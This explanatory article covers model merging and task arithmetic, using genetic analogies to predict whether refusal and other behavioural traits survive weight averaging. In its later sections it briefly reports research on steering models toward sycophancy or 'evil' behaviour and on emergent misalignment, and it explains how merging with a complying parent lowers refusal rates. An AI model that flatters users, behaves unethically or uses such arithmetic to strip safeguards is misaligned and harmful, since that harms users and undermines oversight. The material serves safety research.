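# Predicting which behavioural and safety traits survive model merging and weight averaging

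## How models are merged, and the genetics of inherited traits

Model merging combines two or more trained neural networks into one by arithmetic on their weights, the numbers that training adjusts. It needs no further training, and the merged model takes no more compute to run than one of the originals. Language model developers use it mostly to combine skills, such as programming and fluency in a particular language. A related technique, distillation, trains a new model to imitate several existing ones.

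A model's weights determine how it behaves as well as what it can do. If one model refuses harmful requests and another built from the same starting point answers them, a model made by averaging their weights might refuse about half the time, nearly always, or nearly never. Testing the merged model will show which, but a forecast would be more useful because the number of possible merges grows quickly. Ten models make 45 pairs, and each pair can be merged in different proportions and by different methods.

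Plant and animal breeders face a similar problem when they try to predict offspring from what they know about the parents. Quantitative genetics, the study of measurable traits such as height or yield, gave them terms for cases where the parents' contributions add up and for the ways they can combine differently.

### Task vectors

Training a language model from scratch is expensive, so most developers start with one that is already trained, called the base model. They then fine-tune it by continuing its training on a smaller dataset, such as worked mathematics problems, Portuguese text or examples of refusals. A fine-tuned model that goes into a merge is called a parent model.

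Subtracting the base model's weights from a parent's weights leaves a list of changes, one for each weight. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, named this list the task vector. Adding the whole task vector back to the base gives the parent again, and adding half of it gives a model halfway between the two. For several parents, *When is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?* (2025) writes the merge with a separate mixing weight λ for each task vector τ:

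merged = base + λ_A × τ_A + λ_B × τ_B + …

For example, a toy network with three weights might have the base (1.0, 2.0, 3.0). Parent A, fine-tuned to refuse harmful requests, has the weights (1.4, 2.1, 2.7), so its task vector is (+0.4, +0.1, −0.3). Parent B, fine-tuned on mathematics, has the weights (0.8, 2.3, 3.5), so its task vector is (−0.2, +0.3, +0.5). With both mixing weights at 0.5, the merged model is (1.1, 2.2, 3.1), which is the plain average of the parents. With both at 1, it is (1.2, 2.4, 3.2), and its second weight is further from the base than either parent's.

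Many fine-tuning runs train only an adapter (usually LoRA), a small set of low-rank weight changes added to a frozen model. Multiplying the adapter's low-rank matrices together gives a task vector like any other.

This arithmetic is exact for the weights but not for behaviour. A network's output is not a linear function of its weights, so adding half of a task vector does not necessarily produce half of its effect.

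### Four merging rules

**Linear averaging** is the rule just shown: each merged weight is a weighted mean of the parents' weights.

**SLERP**, short for spherical linear interpolation, treats each parent's weights as an arrow from the origin and moves along an arc from one arrow to the other instead of along the straight line. *Querit-Reranker* (2026), a report on a model that ranks search results, gives the formula, where Ω is the angle between the arrows and t runs from 0 to 1:

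slerp(A, B; t) = [sin((1−t)Ω) / sin Ω] × A + [sin(tΩ) / sin Ω] × B

The angle between the toy parents is about 12 degrees. At t = 0.5, SLERP gives each parent a coefficient of 0.503, compared with 0.5 in linear averaging, and the result is (1.106, 2.213, 3.118). For any angle Ω between the parents, the SLERP midpoint is the linear average multiplied by 1/cos(Ω/2). Two light fine-tunes of one base differ by much less than 12 degrees, so the two methods should give nearly the same result for them.

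SLERP merges two models at a time. To merge more, developers merge a pair and then merge the result with the next model, as *Bagging-Based Model Merging for Robust General Text Embeddings* (2026) describes. The order can matter a good deal. Hu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Model Kinship for Merging Large Language Models*, merged the same three models in three different orders and got average benchmark scores of 58.8, 68.1 and 61.4. Unequal shares may explain part of the spread. If every step mixes evenly, the last model makes up half of the result and the first two about a quarter each. *Querit-Reranker* corrects for this by weighting each added model by its share of the total so far, so the third of three equal models gets an interpolation weight of t = 1/3.

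**TIES** stands for "trim, elect sign and merge". Yadav, Tam and colleagues (2023), in *TIES-Merging*, designed it to deal with interference between task vectors. If a weight matters to one parent and hardly changed in the other, averaging halves a change that mattered. If the parents moved it in opposite directions, averaging cancels both changes. The rule works on task vectors, in this order:

1. Trim. Keep the largest entries of each task vector by magnitude and set the rest to zero. Yadav and colleagues' standard recipe keeps the top 20%. Keeping two of three in the toy case leaves (+0.4, 0, −0.3) and (0, +0.3, +0.5).
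2. Elect signs. For each weight, add up the trimmed entries and take the sign of the total. At the third weight −0.3 and +0.5 sum to +0.2, so plus wins.
3. Average. For each weight, take the mean of only those nonzero entries that have the winning sign, here (+0.4, +0.3, +0.5). Multiply by a scaling factor and add the result to the base.

With a scaling factor of 1, the merged model is (1.4, 2.3, 3.5). Parent A's change to the first weight survives in full, whereas linear averaging left a quarter of it. A's change to the third weight is lost. If refusal depended on that weight, the merged model would inherit it entirely from parent B.

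The name "TIES" does not always refer to the same algorithm. *SimMerge* (2026) describes a "TIES-style" rule that compares the signs of the parents' weights themselves and keeps the larger weight when the signs conflict. All the toy weights are positive, so there would be no conflict, and this version would return the linear average if the trimming threshold were low.

**DARE** ("drop and rescale") modifies each task vector before another rule combines them. It sets each entry to zero with probability p and divides the remaining entries by 1 − p. This can work because a layer computes each output as a sum of weights times inputs, so a task vector contributes a sum of weight changes times inputs. Each term in that sum is kept with probability 1 − p and, if kept, is multiplied by 1/(1 − p), so the expected sum stays the same. Yu, Yu and colleagues (2023) found in *Language Models are Super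 Mario* that they could drop 90% and sometimes 99% of the entries with little loss of performance, but that dropping 30% or 40% without rescaling made results noticeably worse.

The toy network is too small for the errors to cancel, so the randomness is easy to see. With p = 0.5, one draw might keep A's first and third entries and B's second, while the opposite draw keeps all the others. The last two rows of the table give the even merge after each draw, and their mean is the linear average.

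| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Parent A | 1.4 | 2.1 | 2.7 |
| Parent B | 0.8 | 2.3 | 3.5 |
| Linear average | 1.1 | 2.2 | 3.1 |
| SLERP, t = 0.5 | 1.106 | 2.213 | 3.118 |
| TIES, top two of three | 1.4 | 2.3 | 3.5 |
| DARE, one draw | 1.4 | 2.3 | 2.7 |
| DARE, the opposite draw | 0.8 | 2.1 | 3.5 |

*Arcee's MergeKit* (Goddard, Siriwardhana and colleagues, 2024), the paper on the most widely known merging software, compares four merging rules on the same two parents, the chat version of Llama 2 7B and a medical model built on the same base. On MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions, the parents scored 35.5 and 24.1, with a mean of 29.8. Linear averaging scored 36.7 and SLERP 36.9, both better than either parent. TIES scored 32.3, and DARE followed by TIES scored 27.6, below the parents' mean. Different settings might reorder these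 results. The medical model had also gone through long further pretraining. Yu and colleagues report that DARE stops working after such pretraining, because the changes grow from about 0.002 per weight to about 0.03.

*Merge and Conquer* (2026), which merges language-adapted weights into instruction-following models, concludes that no merging rule is best everywhere. Linear merging did worst for Basque. Breadcrumbs, a sparsifying rule, made the merged model collapse entirely when translating Galician and Catalan. A forecast about a merged model therefore has to name the merging rule as well as the parent models.

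### Why the parents need a common ancestor

All four rules match each weight in one network with the weight at the same position in the other. This makes no sense for two networks with separate origins, as a very small example shows.

A network with two inputs and two hidden units can output the first input minus the second (for positive inputs). In one copy of this network, hidden unit 1 receives the first input and feeds the output with weight +1, and hidden unit 2 receives the second input and feeds the output with weight −1. In a second copy, the hidden units are swapped, but the network computes the same function. Averaging the two copies' weights gives a network in which each hidden unit receives half of each input and feeds the output with weight (+1 − 1)/2 = 0, so the averaged network returns zero for every input.

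This freedom to reorder hidden units is called permutation symmetry. *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) reports that a simple three-layer network with 512 units per layer has about 10^3498 equivalent orderings, and ResNet-50, a common image classifier, has about 10^55109. The ordering a training run ends up in depends only on the random seed.

Two networks that start from the same random weights can still perform badly when their weights are averaged. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, trained two copies of a randomly initialised image classifier on the same data in different random orders, then measured the error of weighted averages of the two. For all but the smallest network, the error between the two copies rose to the level of random guessing. This rise is called a barrier. They then trained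 a single network for a while before copying it, and the barrier disappeared if they made the copies late enough, which was after 3% of training for a small ResNet and 20% for ResNet-50. Networks with no such barrier between them are called linearly mode connected.

Fine-tunes of one language model split off after the whole of pretraining, far later than that. Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, a survey, call shared pretrained initialisation the most important single condition for merging, since each hidden unit keeps the role that pretraining gave it. They also quote a standard bound. The loss (prediction error) of an even average exceeds the parents' mean loss by at most

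(L/8) × (distance between the parents)²

where L is a cap on how sharply the loss curves. Doubling the distance between the parents quadruples the possible damage, so a common ancestor helps less when the parents have moved far away from it.

The bound applies only to loss. Loss averages over a large amount of text, and harmful requests may be a tiny part of it, so a merged model can have an excellent loss and a much lower refusal rate than its safer parent. Linear mode connectivity is a reason to expect that a merge will work at all, but it doesn't predict which parent's behaviour the merged model will show.

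Models without a common ancestor can sometimes be merged if their hidden units are aligned first. Ainsworth and colleagues reordered the units of one network to match another, and merged two independently trained ResNets with no loss barrier on CIFAR-10, a small image benchmark. A barrier remained on the much larger ImageNet. Goddard and colleagues wrote in 2024 that such methods were not yet as widely adopted as ordinary merging.

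### From checkpoint averaging to common practice

Averaging the weights of neural networks goes back at least to the 1990s. In 2018 researchers found that averaging checkpoints from a single training run gives a model that generalises better. In 2022 Mitchell Wortsman and colleagues extended averaging to separate runs with "model soups". A developer who fine-tunes for one task typically tries many settings and keeps the model from the best run. A soup instead averages the weights of models from several runs, and often performs better than the best single model.

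In a soup, all the parent models perform the same task. Ilharco and colleagues added the task vectors of models specialised for eight different image classification tasks. Adding two task vectors kept, on average, 98.9% of the specialised models' accuracy on their own tasks. Adding all eight kept at most 91.2%.

Their other experiment is more relevant to behaviour. They fine-tuned GPT-2 Large, a small language model from 2019, on toxic internet comments, after which 57% of its outputs were toxic. Subtracting the resulting task vector from the original model reduced its share of toxic outputs from 4.8% to 0.8% and hardly changed its ability to predict ordinary text. Subtracting a random vector of the same size had no effect. This was early evidence that a task vector can carry an unwanted behaviour separately from general competence. However, the model was tiny by present standards, and the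 fine-tuning data had directly targeted the behaviour.

By 2026 merging had become routine. *Model Merging*, a doctoral thesis (Crisostomi, 2026), reports that companies often use soups to produce their best models, while the open-source community mostly merges models with different specialities. It also reports that merges make up roughly 30% of the models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking. When fine-tuning has damaged a model's general skills, such as following instructions, a developer can recover some of them by averaging the fine-tuned model with its base.

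Typical merges are modest. The *Amadeus-Verbo Technical Report* (2025) describes using SLERP to merge Portuguese fine-tunes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with the official instruction-following versions, in proportions that vary by layer. *Querit-Reranker* merged checkpoints from different data mixtures into the deployed model.

Some parent models are themselves merges. In *One Offset, Many Models*, Dang and Ngo (2026) audited 31 public models that 26 groups had fine-tuned to pick one of a few labels, and found that one had been fine-tuned from the weight average of two others. Eleven of the 31 came with no information on their training, so anyone who wants to predict a merge's traits from its parents' ancestry will often lack the records to do so.

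### The genetics

A gene can come in different variants. Most animals and many plants carry two copies of each gene, one from each parent, so with two variants, a and A, an individual is aa, Aa or AA. Suppose that two genes influence the height of a plant, in centimetres (the table omits plants with one b and one B):

| | aa | Aa | AA |
|---|---|---|---|
| bb | 100 | 118 | 120 |
| BB | 110 | 138 | 150 |

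In the bb row, going from aa to AA adds 20 cm, or 10 cm for each copy of A. This 10 cm per copy is the variant's *additive effect*.

Crossing a pure aa plant with a pure AA plant, both bb, produces offspring that are all Aa. The average of the parents' heights, called the *midparent value*, is 110 cm, and purely additive inheritance predicts this height for the offspring. But the offspring are 118 cm tall. The extra 8 cm is due to *dominance*, a departure from the midpoint between the two variants of one gene.

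*Epistasis* is interaction between genes. Start from aabb at 100 cm. Replacing a with A adds 20 cm, and replacing b with B adds 10 cm, so a plant with both replacements should reach 130 cm. It reaches 150 cm. The interaction is what remains after subtracting the separate effects:

150 − 120 − 110 + 100 = 20 cm

Hallgrímsdóttir and Yuster note in *A complete classification of epistatic two-locus models* that Ronald Fisher used the word "epistasy" in 1918 for this kind of departure from additivity. Their notation measures effects from the mean of the four pure types, not from aabb. It gives A an average additive effect of 15 cm and spreads the interaction over the four types as plus or minus 5 cm. Both descriptions fit the same table. Measuring from aabb is more convenient for merging because the base model is an obvious starting point. The interaction can then be calculated with the same subtraction,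 using scores for the base, the base plus task vector A, the base plus task vector B, and the base plus both.

In *A Mereological Approach to Higher-Order Structure in Complex Systems*, Jansma (2025) derives that subtraction for any system that can be divided into subsets, and shows that the same formula gives both epistasis in genetics and certain measures of interaction in physics and AI.

Whether two task vectors interact depends on the scale used to measure their effects. Hallgrímsdóttir and Yuster point out that studies of disease commonly test for additivity in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1−p), and the choice of scale matters for refusal rates too. Suppose a base model refuses 50% of harmful requests, and either of two task vectors alone raises this to 88%. Adding both gains to the base rate gives 126%, which is impossible. In log-odds, the base is at 0 and each task vector adds 2,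 for a total of 4, which corresponds to 98%. If the model with both task vectors does refuse 98%, there is no interaction in log-odds but an interaction of −28 percentage points in rates.

*Heritability*, in the narrow sense that breeders use, is the share of a trait's variance in a population that comes from additive effects. If plant heights in a field have a variance of 100 cm² and additive effects account for 40 cm² of it, heritability is 0.4. Breeders use this to predict that when two parents average 10 cm above the field's mean height, their offspring will average 4 cm above it. Because heritability describes a population rather than a single plant, it can differ in another field with different soil.

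*Genetic correlation* is the degree to which inherited effects on two traits vary together. If the variants that make wheat taller also make it ripen later, a breeder who selects for height also gets later-ripening wheat. This can happen because one gene affects both traits, or because two genes sit close together on a chromosome and are inherited together. Similarly, a change that makes a language model refuse fewer harmless requests may also make it refuse fewer harmful ones.

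### Merging and breeding

Hu and colleagues compare merging to reproduction in wheat, and repeated merging to artificial selection. They propose a measure of relatedness between parents, "model kinship", and liken the stagnation they saw after merging close relatives to inbreeding. Their "merge gain" is the merged model's average score minus the mean of its parents' scores, which in genetics is the departure from the midparent value. In one merge, the parents scored 63.7 and 66.3 and the merged model scored 66.8, a gain of 1.8 points. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) traces family trees through 1.86 million public models, but leaves merges out of its genetic analysis so that every model has a single parent, as in asexual reproduction.

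The fuller correspondence in the table below is a reconstruction, not an established theory of merging. It pairs each genetic term with something measurable on a set of models and a fixed set of prompts. Dominance fits worst because a merged network has only one value for each weight, with no second copy.

| Genetic term | Counterpart in merging |
|---|---|
| Additive effect | Change in a trait score when one task vector joins the base model |
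| Midparent value | Mean of the parents' trait scores, weighted by their mixing weights if these are unequal |
| Dominance | One parent's score prevailing in an even merge |
| Epistasis | Score with both task vectors, minus each score with one, plus the base model's score |
| Genetic correlation | Correlation, over many task vectors, between their effects on two traits |
| Heritability | Share of the variance in a trait, over a population of merged models, that additive effects explain |

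## When a merged model's behaviour is the average of its parents'

A network's output is not linear in its weights, but it can be close to linear over small weight changes. If two parent models lie near enough to their base model, averaging their weights should therefore roughly average their behaviour. A Taylor expansion, which approximates a function near a point from its slope and curvature there, gives the size of the error and splits it into parts that resemble dominance and epistasis in genetics.

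### Slope and curvature

Let f be a model's score on one trait, such as the log-odds that it refuses a particular harmful request. Let a and b be the task vectors of parents A and B. For a small change d to the base model's weights,

f(base + d) ≈ f(base) + g·d + ½ dᵀHd

The vector g holds the slope of the score with respect to each weight, so g·d is the sum of all the weight changes, each multiplied by its slope. H is the matrix of second derivatives, whose entry for each pair of weights is how much a change in one alters the slope for the other. For a model with 8 billion weights, H would have 64 billion billion entries, so nobody writes it out, but the scores of a few merged models are enough to measure its effects.

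With the slope term alone, parent A scores f(base) + g·a and parent B scores f(base) + g·b. An even merge adds half of each task vector and scores f(base) + ½ g·a + ½ g·b, which is the midparent value.

Curvature changes this. It adds ½ aᵀHa to parent A's score and ½ bᵀHb to parent B's, but ⅛ (a + b)ᵀH(a + b) to the merged model's. Subtracting the parents' mean from the merged score leaves

merged − midparent ≈ −⅛ (a − b)ᵀH(a − b)

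The vector a − b connects the two parents, so only the score's curvature along that line matters. If the score curves upwards along it, the merged model scores below the midparent value, just as the middle of a hanging rope lies below a straight line between its ends.

Adding both task vectors in full is a different operation. Here the terms that involve only one parent cancel, and the interaction is

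f(base + a + b) − f(base + a) − f(base + b) + f(base) ≈ aᵀHb

This is the subtraction that gave 20 cm for the plants. The cross term aᵀHb measures how much A's update changes the effect of B's update, so it is the counterpart of epistasis.

As a toy example, let x be the share of A's update in the model and y the share of B's, and suppose the score is 4x − 2y − x² + xy.

| Model | x | y | Score |
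|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Base plus half of A's update | 0.5 | 0 | 1.75 |
| Parent A | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Parent B | 0 | 1 | −2 |
| Even merge | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both updates in full | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The midparent value is 0.5, but the even merge scores 1. Half of that gap comes from curvature along A's own update. Applying half of the update gives 1.75, whereas half of its full effect would be 1.5. This resembles dominance in the plants, where one copy of a variant had more than half the effect of two. The other half of the gap comes from the interaction between the updates, which is 2 − 3 + 2 + 0 = 1 when both are at full strength. When both are at half strength, the interaction is a quarter as large, or 0.25.

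To tell these two causes apart, researchers have to score the base model with half of each update added separately, as well as the even merge.

For uneven merges with mixing weights α and 1 − α, the factor ⅛ becomes α(1 − α)/2. A 90:10 merge has a factor of 0.045, about a third of the factor for an even merge, so it should be closer to its weighted midparent value. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Emergence of Cross-Task Linearity in Pretraining-Finetuning Paradigm*, prove a bound that multiplies this factor by the largest curvature and the squared distance between the parents. For an even merge, their bound has the same form as the bound on loss that Song and Zheng quote.

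Wortsman and colleagues also arrived at the factor in *Model soups* (2022), when they compared averaging the parents' weights with averaging their outputs. In their formula, a loss that curves upward favours weight averaging. Loss usually curves upward near a minimum, which is where training leaves a model. But training does not generally minimise or maximise the refusal rate on the prompts in a test, so curvature could push a merged model's refusal rate above or below the midparent value.

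### How straight the path is

Zhou and colleagues tested linearity inside the network by comparing a weight-averaged model's activations, layer by layer, with the average of its parents' activations. In image classifiers and in T5, an older text model, the two sets of vectors pointed in almost the same direction and had similar lengths, even when the parents had trained on different tasks. More pretraining improved the match, while the similarity of the two fine-tuning tasks made little difference. The researchers left testing large language models to later work.

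A merged model may behave badly even when its activations are very close to the average of its parents' activations. *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* (2026) accepts that the remaining difference is small but attributes the damage from merging to it, and finds that the direction of the difference matters, not its size.

Hidekel and Raviv (2026), in *Watch Where You Linearize*, tested the slope term directly. They took a model fine-tuned for one task, added another task's vector, scaled to one fifth, and compared the actual change in the model's outputs with the change the slope predicts. They measured the slope at both the base model and the fine-tuned model that received the update. The table gives the cosine between predicted and actual change, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions.

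| Model | Slope measured at the base | Slope measured at the receiving model |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 (images) | 0.12 | 0.95 |
| RoBERTa-base, adapters | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| Pythia-410M, adapters | 0.23 to 0.68 | 0.92 |
| Pythia-1.4B, adapters | 0.53 to 0.54 | 0.97 to 0.98 |

If the second-order expansion were exact, the slope along b would be g·b at the base and g·b + aᵀHb at parent A. These differ by the interaction term aᵀHb, so a gap between the columns is a sign of interaction. In CLIP, a model that matches images with text, fine-tuning for one task almost completely changed how another task's vector affected the outputs.

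The cosine collapsed only when Hidekel and Raviv moved from the receiving model back along its own task vector. When they measured the slope at points as far from the receiving model as the base is, but in random directions, the cosine stayed at 0.945, so distance did not cause the collapse. Most of the change happened within the first 50 training steps, when the weights had covered about a fifth of their final distance. The slope at the base may therefore give a poor forecast even when the weight changes are small.

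The language results are more encouraging, though they come from pilot experiments, with only two pairs of tasks for the largest model. The method could rank changes in a model's loss on fixed text, but it could not predict which freely written answers would get worse, and refusal is a property of freely written answers.

For a complete merge of six tasks, the slope at the receiving model gave cosines of only 0.67 to 0.79. Using slopes at two points along the path to the merge raised the cosines to between 0.96 and 0.99. The path therefore bends, but smoothly enough that a second measurement corrects most of the error.

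### Weight disentanglement

An older explanation of why task vectors add is that fine-tuning stays in the region where the slope term is enough, called the tangent space. Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, tested this on CLIP by replacing the network with its first-order approximation, which leaves out curvature, and adding the task vectors for eight image classification tasks. The largest model's average accuracy fell from 85.1% to 75.2%, so curvature had been contributing to accuracy.

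They proposed a weaker condition, weight disentanglement. For two task vectors it requires that the merged model's output on any input x split into separate parts:

f(x; base + αa + βb) = h_A(x; αa) + h_B(x; βb) + h_0(x)

Here h_A is zero except on task A's inputs, h_B is zero except on task B's, and h_0 is zero on both. If A trained on harmful requests and B on mathematics, a disentangled merge responds to harmful requests as if only A's update were present, to mathematics as if only B's were, and to everything else as the base model would.

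Under disentanglement, the effects of the two updates add, but each effect can still be a nonlinear function of its own mixing weight. For example, half of A's update might restore nearly all of A's refusals. The merged model would then refuse harmful requests far more often than the average of its parents' rates, even though the updates don't interact. In genetic terms, disentanglement rules out the equivalent of epistasis (interaction between different genes) but not of dominance (interaction between the two copies of one gene).

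Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues measured it by counting how often adding a second task vector changed a prediction on the first task's inputs. These changes were rare near the base model and became common when the mixing weights exceeded 1. The property also depended on pretraining. Small vision networks fine-tuned from random weights averaged 48.5% accuracy on their own tasks, but adding their task vectors together produced a model that averaged 5.5%, about the same as the untrained network.

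Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic*, point out that disentanglement describes the outcome without explaining it. They propose that it occurs because a model uses separate internal features for separate tasks. To first order, task B's update then has almost no effect on task A, because it changes only weights to which A's outputs are insensitive. They also write that this rarely holds in practice, since tasks often share features and shared features usually cause interference. Refusing a dangerous chemistry question probably depends on some of the features used to answer a harmless one.

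A more basic difficulty for safety traits is that weight disentanglement, as Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues define it, assumes that the tasks have no inputs in common. When one parent refuses harmful requests and the other has learned to comply with them, both updates act on the same prompts, so the definition doesn't cover this case. The merged score could still be the sum of the two effects, but evidence from separate image datasets gives little reason to expect that.

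A developer can also make the network linear. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues fine-tuned the network's first-order approximation, so that an even merge gives exactly the mean of the parents' raw outputs. Adding eight task vectors then gave 88.5% accuracy in the largest model, compared with 85.1% for ordinary fine-tuning. However, each parent may learn less. Across Hidekel and Raviv's six tasks, models fine-tuned this way averaged 87.5% on the task they were trained for, compared with 93.8% for ordinary fine-tunes.

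The ordinary eight-task merges of 2023 kept between 76.5% and 88.8% of the separate models' accuracy, and larger models kept more. These historical figures describe plain sums of image classifiers and can't be used to predict how much refusal behaviour a current language model would keep after merging.

### Log-odds and thresholds

Merging would not average refusal rates even if the network were perfectly linear. A language model computes a raw score for each possible next token and converts the scores into probabilities. For a choice between two options, the log-odds equal the difference between their raw scores, so if merging averages the raw scores, it also averages the log-odds. It does not average the probabilities, because they are a nonlinear function of the log-odds.

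If one parent's log-odds of refusing are +6 and the other's are −2, their refusal rates are 99.8% and 12%. An even, additive merge averages the log-odds to +2 and so refuses 88% of the time, whereas the average of the two refusal rates is 56%.

| Share of the refusing parent | Log-odds of the merge | Refusal rate | Average of the parents' rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −2 | 12% | 12% |
| 25% | 0 | 50% | 34% |
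| 50% | +2 | 88% | 56% |
| 75% | +4 | 98% | 78% |
| 100% | +6 | 99.8% | 99.8% |

Refusal looks dominant if we consider only the rates. But with parents at log-odds of +2 and −6, the same additive rule puts the merged model at −2, and compliance looks dominant. The merged model refuses 12% of the time, although the parents' rates of 88% and 0.2% average 44%. In both cases, the merged model's refusal rate is closer to that of the parent whose log-odds are further from zero, and this happens without any curvature or interaction in log-odds.

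Geneticists face a similar problem with traits that are either present or absent, such as a disease. In the liability-threshold model, many genes each add a little to a hidden continuous quantity called liability, and the disease appears in anyone whose liability exceeds a threshold. Two healthy parents can differ greatly in liability, and their children's risk depends on those liabilities.

A model that always refuses a certain request can lose much of its margin, meaning its distance from the threshold at which it would comply, before anyone sees a change. Wang (2026), in *Unified Dynamics of Training, Learning, and Inference in Neural Networks*, observed this effect in a small network trained on four skills. Rewarding one skill more than the others reduced the other three skills' margins but at first left their accuracy intact. When all the reward went to one skill, the others' accuracy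 fell by 39 percentage points.

This makes very safe parents hard to use in a forecast. If a parent refuses all of 500 independent harmful prompts, its true failure rate is probably below 0.6%, which puts its log-odds of refusing above 5. If the other parent is at −2, the merged model refuses 82% of the time when the safe parent is at +5 and 97% of the time when it is at +9. A test of 500 prompts would usually not distinguish those two safe parents. Harder prompts would, and so would measuring the probability that the model assigns to refusing instead of counting refusals.

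Pooling prompts causes another error. Suppose that half the prompts have refusal log-odds of +6 and half have −2, for an overall refusal rate of 56%. An update that adds 2 to each prompt's log-odds raises the overall rate to 75%, but the log-odds of that overall rate rise by only about 0.9. The update looks weaker in the total because the model already refused the +6 prompts almost every time. It is therefore better to forecast each prompt's refusal rate separately and then average the rates.

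### When the scale looks like an interaction

Evolutionary biologists call this kind of effect *global epistasis*. The effects of mutations add up in a hidden trait, and the measured quantity is a curved function of that trait. Schulte, Alqatari and colleagues (2025), in *Functional bottlenecks can emerge from non-epistatic underlying traits*, contrast it with *network epistasis*, in which particular mutations affect one another and no single change of scale makes the effects add up.

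The shape of the curve determines what the false interaction looks like. *Global epistasis on fitness landscapes*, a review, shows that additive mutations have increasing returns where the curve steepens. Refusal rates below 50% behave this way. One update of +2 log-odds raises a rate of 1.8% to 12%, and a second identical update raises it to 50%. Above 50% the returns diminish, which is why two such updates seemed to interact in the earlier example that started from 50%.

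A standard check is to plot measured scores against the scores an additive model predicts. *Detecting High-Order Epistasis in Nonlinear Genotype-Phenotype Maps* used simulations to show that the two kinds of epistasis leave different patterns in this plot. A curved scale puts all the points on a single curve, while specific interactions scatter them around it. The same plot would work for merged models, with one point for each merge.

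It takes many merges, however, because with only a base model, two parents and their sum, a nonlinear change of scale can often make the scores add. *Protein sequence landscapes are not so simple* argues that a global curve can always account for specific interactions, and vice versa, so the choice between them depends on which description is more meaningful. For refusal, log-odds are justified by how the model computes probabilities. Fixing that scale in advance is safer than searching for one that makes the interaction disappear.

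If B's update raises the base model's refusal rate from 50% to 60% but lowers parent A's from 88% to 70%, and the differences exceed sampling error, then the two updates interact on any reasonable scale. This is because any increasing function of the refusal rate preserves the direction of both changes.

Biologists can sometimes test every combination of mutations. Schulte and colleagues reanalyse an experiment on a red and a blue variant of a fluorescent protein, which differ by 13 mutations. The original experimenters measured all 8,192 combinations and found network epistasis as well as global epistasis. Thirteen task vectors would also produce 8,192 merged models, even with every mixing weight fixed at 0 or 1.

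### Steering a model with a behaviour vector

Adding a behaviour to a model by arithmetic works in practice. In *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic* (2025), Fierro and Roger fine-tuned one copy of a model to show a behaviour and another to show its opposite. They subtracted the second copy's weights from the first's to get a direction, which they then added to a model's weights or subtracted from them. They call this contrastive weight steering. Both copies also learn things unrelated to the behaviour, such as the length and format of the training answers, and the subtraction cancels much of what they share.

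Activation steering leaves the weights alone and adds a vector to the model's internal activations while it runs. In a comparison of the two methods on sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, weight steering carried over better to questions unlike the training data. It changed the substance of answers, while activation steering often changed only their tone. A direction for "evil" behaviour, trained on simple questions, also led the model to pick unethical options in multiple-choice tests. When the model reasoned in writing before answering, activation steering produced more contradictions between the reasoning and the final answer than weight steering did.

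The refusal experiment is closest to an ordinary merge. Fierro and Roger trained a model to answer school mathematics problems without refusing, then tested it on harmful questions phrased as mathematics problems. Adding a refusal direction to the weights, built from a narrow set of obviously harmful questions, restored some of the missing refusals and preserved the gain in mathematics. Activation steering built from the same data did not work. Mixing that data into the mathematics training generalised surprisingly well, so a developer who can still retrain the model may not need weight arithmetic.

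Steering far enough along any of these directions damages general capabilities, although weight steering usually changed behaviour more before that happened. Fierro and Roger checked for side effects mainly with narrow multiple-choice tests, which could miss damage to longer answers. They also found early evidence that the "evil" direction can be used to detect emergent misalignment, in which a model learns broadly harmful behaviour from narrow harmful examples. Fine-tuning on data that causes emergent misalignment usually moved the weights in a similar direction.

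These results support the sign of the slope term more than its size. A direction trained on one copy of a model had the intended effect on another copy with different fine-tuning, so interaction did not cancel the effect. But the experimenters chose how strongly to apply each direction by trying several strengths. Forecasting would require computing the resulting refusal rate from the parents beforehand, which they did not do.

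### Personality traits, alone and together

Sun, Baek and Kim (2025), in *Personality Vector*, fine-tuned ten copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, each on dialogues that expressed a high or low level of one of the Big Five personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. They then added each task vector to the original model at strengths from 0.1 to 2. Another language model scored the resulting models' answers to a personality interview from 1 to 5.

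For a single trait, the correlation between the strength and the score was above 0.9. This shows that the score rose steadily with strength, but the relationship may not be linear, since a gentle S-curve can also give a correlation this high. Agreeableness scores ranged from 1.1 to 4.9, and strengths above 1 exaggerated a trait beyond the fine-tuned model's level.

Subtracting a vector is a harder test of whether a trait responds linearly. If it did, subtracting the vector would have the opposite effect to adding it. The table compares the two using Sun and colleagues' scores.

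| Trait | Original model | High vector added | High vector subtracted | Low vector added | Low vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 4.24 | 5.00 | 2.28 | 2.06 | 3.44 |
| Conscientiousness | 3.65 | 4.89 | 2.76 | 2.02 | 3.22 |
| Extraversion | 2.80 | 4.48 | 1.35 | 1.95 | 2.75 |
| Agreeableness | 4.24 | 4.69 | 2.60 | 1.33 | 3.60 |
| Neuroticism | 2.57 | 4.38 | 1.30 | 2.20 | 1.75 |

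The high-extraversion vector has a close to linear effect, since adding it raises the score by 1.68 points and subtracting it lowers the score by 1.45. The vectors for low traits don't behave this way. Sun and colleagues write that subtracting them raised the scores, but the scores they report are below the original model's for all five traits. Adding the low-agreeableness vector lowers the score by 2.91 points, and subtracting it also lowers it, by 0.64. If the effect were linear, subtracting the vector would have raised the score, so the response is curved even along a single update.

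This is probably because the vectors contain more than personality. All ten overlap, with cosines above 0.3 even between high and low versions of the same trait, presumably because each fine-tune also taught the model to chat like a person with feelings. After subtraction, the models began to answer that as an AI they had no feelings, and the interview scores fell whichever trait was involved. Fierro and Roger subtract opposite fine-tunes from each other to remove this kind of shared content.

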